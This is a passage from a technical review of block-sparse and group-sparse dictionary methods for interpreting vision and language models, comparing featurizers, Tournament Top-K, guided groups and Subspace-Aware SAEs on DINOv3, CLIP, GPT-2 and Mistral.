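The researchers also measured how many dimensions blocks use, using stable rank. For a block of size 16, this is 1 if the block varies along a single direction and 16 if it varies equally along all of them. Even with 16 dimensions available, the average stable rank levelled off near three. The researchers conclude that visual concepts in DINOv3 typically have two to four dimensions. But stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. By effective rank, another measure in their appendix, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of size 16 use about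 ten dimensions. And neither measure gives the dimension of a single concept if a block contains more than one.

Jerpelea and Ananthram found such mixed blocks on synthetic data, where one three-dimensional block sometimes held up to three separate linear features. To address this, they trained a dictionary with 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks. Larger blocks tended to have larger norms, so they were selected too often. When each norm was divided by the square root of the block's size, smaller blocks were selected too often instead. A correct assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks, but training never reached it, because a feature that settles in the wrong block early on can't move without temporarily raising the loss.

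### Concepts that split across blocks

Blocks also do not reliably keep a concept together. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten featurizers from different random starting points. A single block almost always recovered each segment, sphere, helix and torus, but other shapes often split across two blocks in one run but not another. A single block captured each feature in at least one run. Doubling or halving the number of blocks did not prevent the splits.

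These splits look different from tiling. The two blocks usually represent nearly perpendicular parts of the same subspace, as if one held a circle's horizontal coordinate and the other its vertical. Both blocks begin to specialize in the same feature early in training, then diverge. Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that each block learns mainly from the inputs on which it fires, which reinforces their differences, but they say they do not fully understand the process.

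The proposed remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from the largest norm down and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already chosen. If two blocks come to overlap heavily, the one that has won more of these contests permanently excludes the other. On the dataset with correlated features, the method raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

They briefly report the same weakness in real models. In featurizers for DINOv3 and the image-text model CLIP, most of the features they examined were split among several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the expected effect on the model. An analyst who finds one block for a concept therefore cannot assume that it holds all the relevant information.

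*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) uses labelled objects to keep related information in one block. The method initializes some blocks from the main directions of DINOv3's activations on patches that show a given type of object. During training, it rewards a chosen block for reconstructing the difference between the object and its surroundings, and for having a large norm where the object appears.

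One test of whether blocks had coherent meanings used dictionaries with 75 blocks. An AI model judged whether pairs of image patches with strong responses shared a specific meaning. The guided method scored 93.4%, and an ordinary block-sparse featurizer scored 59.9%. A version with the same object losses but without the special starting directions scored 67.9%. An ordinary featurizer with only 75 blocks probably has to combine many concepts, so its score may not apply to larger dictionaries.

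The benefit partly extends to objects that were not labeled in training. One guided block detected 66.1% of the images containing these objects, compared with 57.2% for an ordinary block, with a false-alarm rate of about 5% for both. With 4,096 blocks, guidance doubled the share of the object's contrast that one block could reconstruct, from 21.4% to 42.8%, but more than half of the contrast was still outside the chosen block. Guidance also reduced the share of variance explained across all activations from 80.4% to 76.9%. It is further limited by its need for labels, because a main reason to train a dictionary is to find variables that nobody thought to label.

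Bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms and Gauderis explored in 2025, use latents that are quadratic functions of the activation instead of linear ones. For a ring in a plane with coordinates x and y, the function x² + y² has the same value at every angle, so one latent can detect the whole ring. Like a block's norm, this value doesn't determine where on the ring an activation lies, so a complete description also needs functions that change with the angle.

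### Subspace-Aware SAEs

Nothing in the basic block-sparse loss prevents splitting when several divisions reconstruct the data equally well. Dalili and Mahdavi add a penalty that does, in a model they call the Subspace-Aware SAE, or SASA. It also selects groups of coordinates by norm. Its loss is

mean ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ‖D_g E_g‖_*, summed over all groups

Here E_g is the group's encoder matrix, so D_g E_g is the linear map that turns an activation into the group's contribution. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* sums how strongly this map acts along each of its principal directions. The penalty weakens directions that contribute little, so a group can use fewer dimensions than it has.

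On the hue circle with λ = 0.1, one group can reach a loss as low as 0.19. If two groups split the circle, one taking hues closer to the horizontal axis and the other taking those closer to the vertical axis, the lowest possible loss rises to 0.33, because the hues in each group still vary in both directions and each group incurs a penalty for both.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this holds for any single feature spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, where d is at least two. The proof assumes that each group has at least d coordinates, that only one group is active at a time, and that λ lies between 0 and t²/d. Every solution with the lowest possible loss then uses the same group for almost all activations, and that group spans exactly the feature's subspace. The proof does not show that training finds such a solution, or that the encoder selects the right groups when several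 features are present.

The penalty only partly adapts a group's size to the dimension of its feature. On synthetic data, it reduced the effective rank of groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above one. Groups for eight-dimensional features kept an effective rank of 7.9.

### Evidence from language models

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 4,096 groups of six directions and 20 groups active per token. They compared it with three types of SAE that had the same number of directions and about the same number of active coordinates.

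| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance preserved by the reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting which member of a family is present | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Score for automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption occurs when the main latents for a concept activate weakly or not at all and other latents represent it instead, as with the Gemini latent for words beginning with "a" described earlier. The first-letter comparison is the fairest because Dalili and Mahdavi scored separate coordinates for every model. For the ten concept families, such as weekdays, countries and animals, they scored a whole SASA group as one unit but scored SAE latents individually, so a group had more capacity to represent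 the family.

The test of family members checks, for instance, whether the units that detect days of the week also show which day it is. Each model could use up to six directions, chosen by how well they detected the family. This selection rule may put a tiled SAE at a disadvantage. If each latent is scored separately, a perfect latent for Tuesday gets an F1 of 0.25 as a detector of days of the week, because it misses the other six. Choosing latents by how well they distinguish the days would be a fairer test of what the SAE contains.

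SASA's lower score for descriptions matters because misleading labels were one reason to look beyond single latents. The test reduces each group to its norm and scores a single explanation of when that norm is large. A group that holds several related values can be hard to summarize this way, and a single description leaves out where each value lies inside the group.

Distinctions can be harder to see in a group than in a collection of narrower latents. For example, one GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six dimensions. The group may represent a general concept of calendar time, or several variables that happened to fit into one group. When it is active, we know that the text mentions a date or season, but we need the coordinates to tell which. Engels and colleagues found separate circles for days, months and years in the same model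 by clustering SAE latents.

In Mistral 7B, one SASA group represents all twelve months in a ring, in calendar order. Removing the part of the activation in a month group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name as the next token from 86.1% to 40.9%, while control interventions left it almost unchanged. Adding a steering vector from the group raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7% on other prompts. The group therefore affects whether the model names a month, but these experiments didn't test whether moving around the ring changes the prediction from March to April. Such control would be the main advantage over steering with one latent.

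Fel and colleagues have tested their featurizers only on vision models, and they suspect that blocks applied directly to language would suit its structure poorly. In a less technical account of the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun write that block sparsity is "unlikely to be the right prior everywhere". Dalili and Mahdavi show that groups can be useful in language models, but they mainly tested families of names, many of which have no order along a curve. A stronger test would be to train blocks on the layers where Claude or Llama represents line position, then check whether one block holds the whole count and whether steering within it moves the line break.
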